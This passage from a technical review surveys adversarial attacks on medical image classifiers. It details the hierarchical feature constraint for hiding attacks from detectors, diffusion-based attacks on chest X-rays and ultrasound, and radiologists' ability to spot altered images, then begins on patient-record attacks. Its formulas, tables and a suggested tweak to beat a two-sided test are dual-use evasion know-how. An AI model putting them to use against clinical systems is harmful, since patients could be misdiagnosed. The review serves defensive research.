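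### The hierarchical feature constraint

Yao and colleagues replaced the guide with a statistical description of all the genuine training images that have the target diagnosis. For each layer *j*, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the features as several bell-shaped clouds:

$$p\big(z^{(j)}\big) = \sum_{m} \pi_m\,\mathcal{N}\big(z^{(j)}\,\big|\,\mu_m,\Sigma_m\big)$$

Each cloud *m* has a centre μ*<sub>m</sub>*, a covariance matrix Σ*<sub>m</sub>* that describes its spread, and a weight π*<sub>m</sub>*, which is its share of the genuine images. Several clouds can describe a varied group of patients better than one can. For example, mild and severe cases of retinal disease might form separate clouds.

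The attack picks the cloud under which the altered image's features are most probable, and then tries to make them more probable still. The logarithm of the probability density under that cloud is

$$\ln\big(\pi_m\,\mathcal{N}(z\,|\,\mu_m,\Sigma_m)\big) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z-\mu_m)^{\top}\,\Sigma_m^{-1}\,(z-\mu_m)$$

The constant doesn't depend on the image, so raising the probability is the same as lowering the squared Mahalanobis distance to the cloud's centre. Yao and colleagues add this distance for every layer to the ordinary loss for the target diagnosis *t*:

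$$J(x') = L(x',t) + \sum_{j} \frac{\lambda_j}{2}\,\big(z^{(j)}-\mu^{(j)}\big)^{\top}\,\big(\Sigma^{(j)}\big)^{-1}\,\big(z^{(j)}-\mu^{(j)}\big)$$

The sum is called the hierarchical feature constraint because it covers all the layers. λ*<sub>j</sub>* sets the weight of layer *j*, and μ and Σ belong to the chosen cloud in that layer. Despite its name, the constraint penalises distance rather than imposing a hard limit on the features, so the attack can produce a slightly unusual feature if that helps to change the diagnosis.

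The attack then takes the same gradient-sign steps as targeted BIM, within the same budget, but uses *J* instead of *L*. The same term can therefore be added to PGD or to the fixed-budget version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The constraint corrects the overshooting that makes ordinary attacks conspicuous. For a classifier with two diagnoses, the gradient of *J* with respect to the last layer's features, counting only that layer's part of the constraint, is

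$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = (1-p_t)\,(w_y-w_t) + \lambda\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The vectors *w<sub>y</sub>* and *w<sub>t</sub>* contain the weights for the correct and the target diagnosis. The first term is the fixed-direction push of an ordinary attack, but its factor 1 − *p<sub>t</sub>* now matters because the second term can outweigh it. As the classifier becomes more certain of the wrong diagnosis, this factor shrinks and the second term pulls the features back towards the centre of the cloud.

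If the attacker could move the features freely, they would settle where the two terms cancel:

$$z-\mu = \frac{1-p_t}{\lambda}\,\Sigma\,(w_t-w_y)$$

At a probability of 99%, the factor 1 − *p<sub>t</sub>* is 0.01, so the features would probably settle very near the centre. The matrix Σ also makes the remaining offset largest in the directions where genuine images vary most, so it is least noticeable. In practice, the match is less exact because the attacker controls only the pixels and has to match genuine features at every layer at once.

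### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier has only two features and adds them to get a score. A positive score means disease. Among genuine cases of the disease, the features centre on (2, 0) and vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. An attacker starts with a healthy patient's image whose features are (−2, 0).

| Image | Features | Score | Squared distance from the disease centre |
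|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | (−2, 0) | −2 | 16 |
| After an ordinary attack | (4, 6) | 10 | 904 |
| After a hidden attack | (1.5, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Both attacks change the diagnosis. The ordinary attack raises both features by 6 because the classifier weights them equally. The resulting squared distance is 2²/1 + 6²/0.04 = 4 + 900 = 904. Nearly all of it comes from the second feature, which is now 30 standard deviations from its average.

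The hidden attack changes the score almost entirely through the first feature, which varies more among genuine patients. Its squared distance from the centre is 0.5²/1 + 0.1²/0.04 = 0.5. If the genuine features follow a bell-shaped distribution, an alarm threshold that lets 95% of genuine cases through is 6.0, far above the attack's distance, and about 78% of genuine cases are further from the centre than the attack. The altered image therefore looks more typical than most real ones. The classifier's confidence is also ordinary, at 83% (a score of 1.6) compared with 88% for a genuine case at the centre.

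Whether an attack is detected depends on how it changes the features as well as on the final score. An image at (0.6, 1.0) also scores 1.6, but its squared distance is about 27, so the detector would flag it.

Every point with a squared distance below 6 passes the detector. These points form an ellipse that extends about 2.4 units to either side of the centre in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. An attack that copies a guide image is aimed at one point in the ellipse, while an attack that uses the feature constraint can succeed at any point in it. This wider choice matters more in a real network, where the attack has to match many features in many layers.

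### Results on three medical tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the constraint on classifiers for diabetic eye disease, pneumonia on chest X-rays, and causes of bleeding on brain CT. They trained the detectors on genuine images and ordinary adversarial examples, then tested them on hidden ones. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters but not which detector was in use or how it was set up.

The table shows the results for PGD with a budget of 1/256. "Caught" is the share of attacks that each detector flagged when it also flagged 10% of genuine images. The support vector machine and neural network detectors are trained on features. Without the constraint, every detector except dropout uncertainty had an AUC of at least 99.4% on each task for which Yao and colleagues reported one.

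| Detector | Retina, AUC | Retina, caught | X-ray, AUC | X-ray, caught | Brain, AUC | Brain, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kernel density | 73.4% | 13.2% | 82.3% | 50.5% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| LID | 73.2% | 35.5% | 49.1% | 1.5% | 49.3% | 23.1% |
| Support vector machine | 23.1% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 75.5% | 51.5% |
| Neural network | 58.6% | 8.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% | – | – |
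| Dropout uncertainty | 35.9% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 1.5% |

The attacks still changed the diagnosis on 99.5% of retinal images, 90.9% of X-rays and all the brain scans. The brain results are the least certain, because the split that Yao and colleagues describe leaves only about 75 scans for the final test.

The Mahalanobis detector's failure is the least surprising result, because its score uses almost the same formula as the attack's constraint. The attack therefore lowers the detector's score directly, even though the attacker doesn't know that this detector is in use. The detector and the constraint also both estimate typical features from the classifier's training images. An attacker who had the classifier's parameters but not its training data would have to use other images, and the two estimates might then match less closely.

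The detectors in the other rows use different formulas, so their results are better evidence that the attack generalises. Some still caught a portion of the attacks. On X-rays, kernel density caught half of them if the hospital accepted false alarms on one genuine image in ten. About 45% of all attempts would then both change the diagnosis and pass the detector, compared with 91% for a hospital that used Mahalanobis distance. But the detector that worked best differed from task to task. The support vector machine caught about half of the attacks on brain scans and none of those on retinal images or X-rays.

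The constraint hid attacks less completely when Yao and colleagues added it to Carlini and Wagner's attack. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 33.0% on retinal images and 22.4% on X-rays, although it caught none of the attacks at the 10% false-alarm rate. The attack's margin loss may be the reason. Its push towards the wrong diagnosis does not weaken gradually as that diagnosis becomes more probable, so it can keep the features further from the centre. This does not fully explain the difference, because on brain scans the AUC was 0.0% with either loss.

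The attack works without a detailed model of the genuine data. On retinal images, the six detectors had an average AUC of 55.4% when Yao and colleagues modeled the genuine features at each layer as a single cloud, and about 50% when they used 64 clouds. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was below 10% in both cases. Matching the average features and their spread therefore accounts for most of the effect.

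Feature distance can evidently also be manipulated outside medicine, and in attacks whose changes are easy to see. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered everyday images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the classifier kept its correct answer. Detectors based on the classifier's output flagged none of these images, but a Mahalanobis detector, which measures feature distance, flagged all of them. An adaptive attack then evaded the Mahalanobis detector with no drop in its success rate.

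### Compared with other adaptive attacks

Yao and colleagues also compared the constraint with copying a guide image and with attacks aimed at one detector. The detector-specific attacks add the kernel density or LID score to the loss instead of the distance to a cloud. The table shows detector AUCs on chest X-rays with a budget of 1/256. "Closest guide" means the attacker chose the guide whose features were already nearest to those of the source image.

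| Attack | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | LID | Support vector machine | Neural network | Diagnosis changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest guide | 80.1% | 38.3% | 71.3% | 9.0% | 87.7% | 53.1% |
| Aimed at kernel density | 58.2% | 66.9% | 71.7% | 15.3% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Aimed at LID | 84.0% | 66.6% | 77.1% | 28.6% | 96.6% | 70.9% |
| Feature constraint | 70.8% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 16.7% | 32.6% | 95.8% |

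Copying the closest guide changed the diagnosis on only about half of the X-rays, which fits the argument that a single patient's features are too specific a target. On retinal images, a randomly chosen guide changed the diagnosis every time, but the Mahalanobis distance detector still had an AUC of 86.1% and the neural network detector had one of 93.7%. The published comparison gives identical detector scores for a random guide on X-rays and the closest guide on retinal images. At least one of these sets of scores is probably a copying error, so both are omitted here.

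The attack aimed at kernel density was the most effective against that detector, but it barely weakened the neural network. The feature constraint weakened all five detectors, although other attacks were sometimes more effective against a particular one. This makes it especially useful to an attacker who doesn't know which detector the hospital uses. An attacker who does know may do better with an attack designed for that detector, so kernel density's partial success in the main results may overstate how well it would resist such an attacker.

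The attack aimed at LID was surprisingly weak even against LID, which detected it with an AUC of 77.1%, compared with 53.6% for the attack using the feature constraint. LID depends on the distances to a set of neighbours, so its gradient may be a poor guide for the attack. A detector that resists an attack on its own score may still fail against attacks with other objectives.

### Attacks computed on a substitute

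An outside attacker has to hide the image from a network whose features they cannot calculate. To test such attacks, Yao and colleagues trained substitute networks and computed BIM attacks on them with a budget of 4/256. The table compares ordinary and hidden attacks.

| Target network and task | Diagnosis changed, ordinary | Diagnosis changed, hidden | Mahalanobis AUC, ordinary | Mahalanobis AUC, hidden |
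|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retina | 83.2% | 68.2% | 100% | 9.1% |
| VGG-16, retina | 88.6% | 73.2% | 89.6% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-50, X-ray | 85.8% | 76.4% | 95.4% | 85.9% |
| VGG-16, X-ray | 98.3% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 8.6% |

Hiding the attack lowered its success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in every case, because part of the budget is used to control features that the real network may compute differently. Yet the hidden attacks evaded the Mahalanobis detector in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the ResNet-50 for X-rays, that detector remained effective, and so did kernel density, which had an AUC of 89.4%.

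These conditions favoured the attacker. The substitutes had the same design and training images as their targets, and Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks weaken when either differs. The budget was also four times as large as in the main experiments. The results show that feature hiding can transfer between closely related networks, but they give little evidence of how well it would work for an attacker who has different data and can only guess the design.

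### When an attack looks too typical

An AUC of 0% means that every attacked image scored lower than every genuine one. The detector still separates the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong order, so someone who knew that all attacks were hidden could reverse the score to detect them.

The detection rates show the same pattern. At a threshold that flags 10% of genuine images, a detector that chose at random would also flag 10% of attacks. Mahalanobis distance caught none on any of the three tasks, and LID caught only 1.5% on X-rays, so attacked images were flagged less often than genuine ones. Yao and colleagues explain that the constraint can pull an attacked image's features closer to the average than those of clean images.

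A two-sided test would flag scores that are unusually low as well as unusually high. In the two-feature example, it would still miss a hidden attack with a squared distance of 0.5, because the central 95% of genuine squared distances runs from about 0.05 to 7.4. With more features, very low distances become rare, because an ordinary patient is likely to be unusual in some respects. If 128 features follow a bell-shaped distribution, genuine squared distances average 128, and 95% of them lie between about 99 and 161. An attack that lowered the distance to 30 would stand out as clearly as one that raised it to 300.

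The attacker can respond to a two-sided test by aiming for a typical distance instead of the smallest possible one. This should not be much harder, since far more combinations of features lie at a typical distance than very near the centre. The attack could stop moving the features toward the centre once they reached that distance. A two-sided test might therefore catch the published attack but miss a small modification of it. The reported AUCs don't show how much the test would improve detection, because they measure performance when only scores in one direction count as suspicious.

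Yao and colleagues also used the constraint's distance as an anomaly detector, and it worked well on images not designed to evade it. They inserted artificial lesions into clean images and measured the distance in the last layer. With one medium-sized lesion, the AUC was 84.9% on retinal images and 94.8% on X-rays. With three large ones, it rose to 97.2% and 99.7%. The lesions rarely changed the classifier's diagnosis, so the distance could reveal anomalies that the diagnosis did not.

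### Limits of the method

The constraint can't be added directly to Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that automatically reduces its step size as the attack progresses. Yao and colleagues report that the added term disrupts this adjustment. This does not protect hospitals, because the constraint works with BIM and standard PGD.

A more important limit is that the constraint controls only features, not pixel statistics or how the classifier's prediction responds to noise. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) built a detector that adds weak random noise to an image and measures how far the prediction moves. A genuine image's prediction should change little, while noise tends to disrupt an adversarial perturbation and move the prediction back towards the original diagnosis. Across chest X-rays, retinal photographs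 and brain MRI, the detector caught an average of 94.8% of attacks, with false alarms on 3.0% of clean images.

Those tests used FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that crosses the boundary between diagnoses. None of these attacks is designed to hide its features or keep the resulting prediction stable under noise. The result shows that a useful signal exists outside the features, but it doesn't show whether that signal would remain under the feature constraint or under an attack designed to remove it.

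### Why fragile features help both sides

Small changes to a medical image easily shift the features a classifier extracts from it, as Yao and colleagues' stress test showed. Ordinary attacks are therefore easy to detect, because they push the features far outside the range of genuine images. Feature hiding works so well because the attacker can use the same sensitivity to move the features back into that range.

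The attacker can also exploit the large number of input values. Yao and colleagues' two-dimensional images have 256 × 256 pixels in three colour channels, or 196,608 values, while the diagnosis depends on far fewer features in the last layer. Many different perturbations can therefore produce the same wrong diagnosis. Unlike an ordinary attack, one with the feature constraint favours perturbations whose other effects look normal.

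If this explanation is right, a larger budget should make hidden attacks harder to detect, even though it makes ordinary ones easier to detect. Yao and colleagues' comparison with CIFAR-10 photographs supports this. Each table entry gives a detector's AUC against ordinary BIM, then its AUC against BIM with the feature constraint.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 8/256 | CIFAR-10, 16/256 | Chest X-ray, 1/256 |
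|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 76.4% → 30.1% | 87.5% → 24.0% | 100% → 71.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.4% → 82.7% | 99.0% → 76.4% | 100% → 0.0% |
| LID | 80.8% → 58.7% | 90.3% → 54.1% | 100% → 48.6% |
| Support vector machine | 96.9% → 87.9% | 99.0% → 85.8% | 100% → 16.7% |
| Neural network | 99.8% → 87.3% | 100% → 80.7% | 100% → 31.8% |

On CIFAR-10, doubling the budget lowered every detector's AUC against hidden attacks. The extra room let the attack match the genuine features more closely.

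Four of the five detectors lost more points on X-rays than on CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the X-ray attack had a much smaller budget. The exception was kernel density, which lost 29 points on X-rays and 46 to 64 on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 photographs are also much smaller than the X-rays and have ten possible labels instead of two, so the comparison does not show whether medical content itself makes attacks easier to hide.

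Yao and colleagues conclude that developers need to make medical features harder for attackers to alter. This would reduce an attacker's ability to hide, but it could also make ordinary attacks harder to detect, because their features would stay closer to the genuine range.

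## Searching among realistic images instead of adding noise

A feature-hiding attack still adds noise to a genuine image, although the noise is hard to detect from the classifier's features. A generative attack instead searches among the outputs of a model trained to produce realistic images. The attacker hopes to find an image that the classifier gets wrong but a scanner could plausibly have produced, so that neither its pixels nor its features look unusual.

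### A thin region among all possible images

An image with 150,528 input values is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space is an image that looks like static. Genuine chest X-rays differ in far fewer ways, such as the size of the heart, the angle of the ribs and the exposure. Researchers therefore often assume that genuine images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a curled sheet of paper in a room.

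*The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (Konz, Gu and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many dimensions such surfaces have. It used almost the same formula as the LID detector, but measured the distances from each image to its 20 nearest neighbours in raw pixels instead of features. The estimate was about 20 dimensions for chest X-rays and 13 for knee X-rays, compared with 43 for ImageNet photographs. Resizing the images hardly changed the results. The method assumes that genuine images are spread evenly around each point, so the figures are approximate.

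If the surface has 20 dimensions out of 150,528, a change in a random direction points almost entirely off it. On average, the part of the change that runs along the surface has only 20/150,528 of the squared length of the whole change, which makes it about 1.2% as long.

### Leaving the surface and moving along it

Adversarial perturbations also move images off the surface, even though they are not random, as Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They made a data set by shifting, slanting, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images counted as genuine. They attacked a classifier with PGD, then searched for the genuine image nearest to each adversarial one. It was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved nearly straight off the surface.

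They then looked for adversarial examples on the surface itself. For this they used a decoder, a model that turns a short list of numbers *z* into an image. The attack changes those numbers by a small amount ζ and leaves the pixels to the decoder:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\zeta_i| \le \eta$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *y* the correct label and η the limit on the change. The resulting images had recognisable alterations, such as an 8 without its tail. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

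A small pixel budget usually protects the meaning of an image, but a move along the surface can turn a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore required the original label to remain the most probable one for the altered image *x′*:

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad p(y\,|\,x') > p(y'\,|\,x') \;\text{ for every other label } y'$$

Nobody knows these true probabilities for medical images, so the closest practical test is whether clinicians still make the original diagnosis when they see the altered image.

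Errors on the surface resemble ordinary mistakes because the same image could turn up in normal use. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training sets grew, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on unaltered test images and attacks along the surface succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. More training data should therefore help against a perfect generative attack, but not against added noise. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing, where the decoder matched the genuine data less closely. With photographs of faces, most of the attack images were unrealistic. Real attackers have the same problem, because a trained generator only approximates the surface.

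### Steering a frozen image generator

Recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, by Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, starts from a genuine X-ray and compresses it into a code *z*<sub>0</sub>. The attack adds random noise ε to the code, and the diffusion model estimates that noise as ε̂, guided by a text prompt. Subtracting the estimate gives a new code, which a decoder turns back into an X-ray:

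$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

The number α is close to 1 when there is little noise. Putting the first equation into the second shows how the attacker can change the image:

$$\hat z_0 = z_0 + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)$$

A perfect noise estimate would return the original code. The attack makes the estimate slightly wrong in a direction that misleads the classifier. When α is 0.95, this error is multiplied by 0.23, so the new X-ray stays close to the original. When α is 0.5, the error is multiplied by 1.

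This white-box attack changes only the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss and passes it back through the frozen classifier and generator to update the encoder. It sets no limit on how much the pixels can change, but among the images that fool the classifier, it keeps the one with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original.

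*Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar design on breast ultrasound. Its generator was a general-purpose version of Stable Diffusion whose text vocabulary did not include the word "benign".

Pal and colleagues argue that their method keeps the altered X-rays on the diffusion model's manifold, the set of images the generator can produce. That set may include images that no X-ray machine would produce. The altered text encoder can also give the generator inputs unlike any it was trained on.

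### What realism scores measure

Studies of generative attacks usually report three scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu\mu'+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2)}$$

In each window, μ and μ′ are the average brightnesses, σ² and σ′² the variances, and σ<sub>*xx′*</sub> measures how the two images vary together. The constants *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> prevent division by very small numbers. Identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a network trained on photographs and measures how much their features differ, so a lower score means the images are more alike.

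The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. It takes features from a photograph network called Inception and compares their averages μ and covariance matrices Σ:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

"Tr" adds up the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID means the collections are more alike, but a single FID value is hard to interpret on its own. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore also computed the FID between two halves of their genuine X-rays, as a baseline for images from the same source.

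None of these scores measures whether the diagnosis has changed. If a lung nodule occupies 1% of an X-ray and the generator erases it, the average SSIM falls by only about 0.01, even if the similarity there drops to zero. FID can miss a single implausible image because it averages over a collection. A low FID also does not mean that an anomaly detector would accept the images, because the detector uses features from the medical classifier, while FID uses features from Inception.

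The scores can also fail to reflect visible faults. When Medghalchi and colleagues removed one term from their attack's loss, SSIM fell only from 0.81 to 0.80 and FID rose only from 43.0 to 43.6, but their example image had more streaks that could obscure fine detail. Abir, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Diffusion Model for Breast Ultrasound Image Augmentation*, lowered the FID of synthetic ultrasound images from 46.0 to 33.3, but classifiers trained partly on those images performed about as well as before.

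### Results on chest X-rays

Pal and colleagues attacked three classifiers that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. The table gives each classifier's AUC, followed by realism scores averaged over this task and a second task involving several diseases.

| Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – | – |
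| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 145.6 |
| PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 86.2 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 62.6 |
| Generative | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 51.2 |

The second task was to detect 15 diseases at once. The generative attack lowered the classifiers' AUCs from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49, while the other attacks lowered them to 0.50–0.56.

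The generative attack did the most damage and had the best realism scores, but the comparison was unfair. Pal and colleagues do not report the budgets for FGSM and PGD, but they describe the FGSM noise as conspicuous and the PGD patterns as visible, so both budgets must have been far larger than necessary. Finlayson and colleagues' PGD attack on chest X-rays was too small to see and lowered the AUC to 0.000. A change of one grey level scores very well on SSIM. In a featureless grey window, the variance rises from 0 to at most 1, and *C*<sub>2</sub> is normally 58.5 for 8-bit images, so SSIM is about 58.5/59.5, or 0.98. An ordinary attack of that size would therefore look more similar to the original than the generative one did, and would probably do more damage.

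PGD also had a strangely small effect on the ResNet, lowering its AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745 even though the changes to the images were visible. In earlier studies, white-box PGD defeated nearly every medical classifier with much smaller perturbations, so the attack may not have been working properly here.

The AUC of 0.39 means that the generative attack itself often failed. If it had reversed every prediction, the AUC would have been 0.

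Pal and colleagues also did not test the classifiers on X-rays that had been compressed and rebuilt without an attack. This process can erase fine detail, which could explain a fall in AUC towards 0.5. But lost detail would not normally push the AUC well below 0.5, as happened with DenseNet and EfficientNet on atelectasis, so at least part of the fall there must come from the attack.

### When the disease changes too

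A clinician compared the readings of original and altered X-rays. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task. Apparently only one clinician took part, since Pal and colleagues list adding more radiologists and measuring their agreement as future work. They don't say how many images either percentage is based on.

An image whose disease has changed is not an adversarial example, so up to 26.2% of the images in the second task do not qualify. Some of the readings could have changed because of the clinician rather than the attack, since doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. A task with more diseases also gives a reading more chances to change. If a change in any one finding counted, seven independent findings, each as stable as atelectasis, would all stay the same only about 75% of the time.

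Changes in the diseases shown cannot explain the whole fall in AUC. Even if every disease label were reversed in 26.2% of the images, a DenseNet that classified all the images as well as before would have its AUC against the old labels fall from 0.83 to about 0.66, well above the measured 0.49.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of retinal images, deliberately changes the disease shown, using diffusion models to generate how an eye might look with a different diagnosis. An ordinary classifier guides this process poorly because following its gradients can produce an image that looks much like the original. The gradients of a classifier trained to resist attacks are more likely to produce recognisable signs of the new disease. A generative attack on a resistant classifier might therefore have to change the disease shown in the image to change the prediction, and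 the result would then not be an adversarial example.

### Untested against detectors

Pal and colleagues ran no anomaly detector, so their results don't show that generative attacks can evade one. The generator restricts which pixels can change, but the loss still pushes the classifier's features towards the wrong diagnosis, much as in an ordinary attack. Mahalanobis distance might detect that shift even if the X-ray looks natural. However, the attack is biased towards images close to the original, which may limit how far the features move.

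They did test defences that change the image or the classifier, using the EfficientNet for several diseases. Without an attack, its AUC was 0.80.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Smoothing | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| JPEG compression | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Training with 50% adversarial images | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
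| Training with 75% adversarial images | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Smoothing and compression did little against the generative attack, as expected of defences meant to remove fine noise. They did equally little against the ordinary attacks, probably because the perturbations were so large. Even with the best defence, the classifier performed only slightly better than chance against any of the four attacks.

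### Ultrasound, altered reports and lesions

Medghalchi and colleagues tested their attack on three collections of breast ultrasound images and three classifiers. The attack changed 74% to 98% of the classifiers' correct diagnoses. Its FID ranged from 20 to 59, compared with 32 to 117 for Diff-PGD, an earlier diffusion attack. Diff-PGD succeeded slightly more often in most of the tests.

The comparison with ordinary attacks is again doubtful. PGD succeeded on only 16% to 57% of images, although its budget was about eight grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On the smallest collection, its SSIM against DenseNet was 0.11, while FGSM scored 0.77 with a larger budget. A smaller change should not make an image so much less similar to the original. The realism scores covered only successful attacks. PGD succeeded on 17% of that collection's 163 images, so its scores there come from at most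 28 images. That is too few to reliably estimate the covariance of 2,048 features, which FID requires.

Medghalchi and colleagues did not run a detector either, and no clinician read the images. They did plot the classifier's last-layer features in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points together. Their attacked images were mixed in with clean ones, while Diff-PGD's were more separate. This suggests that their attack might evade a detector, but reducing hundreds of features to two dimensions can hide the unusual combinations that Mahalanobis distance picks up, and the plot gives no detection rate.

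*CoRPA* generates a new X-ray from an altered medical report. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) changed the findings in reports and gave the altered reports to a version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays. When they replaced one sign of a disease with another sign of the same disease, such as a different description of fluid around the lung, the images caused errors 47% of the time, averaged over seven classifiers. When they added a second disease, the error rate was 88%. This rate is high partly because a classifier was counted as correct only if it ranked the two diseases first and second, and these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

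The attack chose its changes at random, without using the classifiers. Yet all seven classifiers fell to nearly the same average AUC (0.52–0.55), from 0.65–0.85 on genuine X-rays. This may be because the generator failed to clearly draw the diseases described in the reports. Radiologists would need to read the images to rule this out.

A trained generator can also produce ordinary noise. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one to make perturbations for skin and retinal images, then confined the perturbations to the diseased area. The attack limits pixel changes and does not search among realistic images.

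Generative attacks may be less useful to attackers without access to the target model. *DeDiAttack*, a 2026 paper on images in general, reports that existing attacks that don't limit pixel changes transfer poorly to unknown models. Pal and colleagues left transfer to future work.

### Can radiologists spot the images?

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms with a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to make images and another to tell them from genuine ones. It added cancer-like tissue to healthy breasts and removed it from diseased ones. The alterations changed the classifier's answer in 251 (69.1%) of 363 cases it had originally got right. Because the edits changed the visible signs of cancer, most of the images were forgeries rather than adversarial examples.

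Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were genuine, without making a diagnosis. Between two rounds of testing, they studied 100 altered images beside the originals. Each table entry gives the result before and after this training.

| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted | Genuine images recognised | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
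| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

The share of altered images a reader spotted is misleading on its own. The least experienced reader spotted 44% of the altered images before training but also failed to recognise 39% of the genuine ones as genuine, so her judgements were little better than guesses. Zhou and colleagues regard training as promising, but it improved overall accuracy for only one of the five readers.

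Images from newer generators may be harder to recognise as synthetic. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), 32 gastroenterologists always recognised images from an older type of generative adversarial network as synthetic, but recognised diffusion images only 22.7% of the time. The test used just four images of each type.

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a larger test with four radiologists and 1,280 chest X-rays from two publicly accessible, general-purpose image generators. The radiologists spotted 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays and mistook 7.6% of the genuine ones for synthetic. They spotted 56.1% of the X-rays generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a real patient's normal X-ray, which is closer to how Pal and colleagues' attack works. These images were not designed to fool a classifier, and an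 attack might leave additional traces. But the radiologists knew to look for synthetic images, which they would not normally expect in routine work.

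## Heart recordings and patient records

Patient records and heart recordings must follow stricter rules than images, since any combination of pixel values makes a valid image file, even one that shows only static. A laboratory result has a unit, a possible range and known relations to other results. A diagnosis code is either present or absent, and a heart trace changes smoothly from one sample to the next. An input that breaks one of these rules can expose an attack before anyone examines the classifier's features.

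### Where a gradient-sign step goes wrong

FGSM moves every input value by the same amount. That suits pixels, which share one scale, but lab results have different scales. A typical sodium level is 140 mmol/L, while a typical creatinine level is 1 mg/dL. Adding 0.5 to both would hardly change the sodium level, but the higher creatinine level could suggest kidney disease. Attackers can fix this by rescaling each measurement, for example to run from 0 to 1, but the step still changes every entry in the record, including the patient's age and sex.

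FGSM also produces invalid codes. If a record has a 0 for "no diabetes" and the budget is 0.1, the step changes it to 0.1 or −0.1, neither of which is a valid code. Rounding to the nearest valid value restores the 0 and undoes that part of the attack. A change survives rounding only if it is larger than 0.5, and then it adds a disease to the record. A short program that checks for fractional codes and impossible values would catch the raw output of FGSM without any machine learning.

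He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that the usual limits on how far an attack may move a record work badly when the data mix categories and numbers. Developers often store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. Switching to another category then always moves the record by √2, or about 1.41, while a numerical value can move by any small amount. A single limit therefore either rules out changes of category or allows very large changes to the numbers.

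### Two linked blood values

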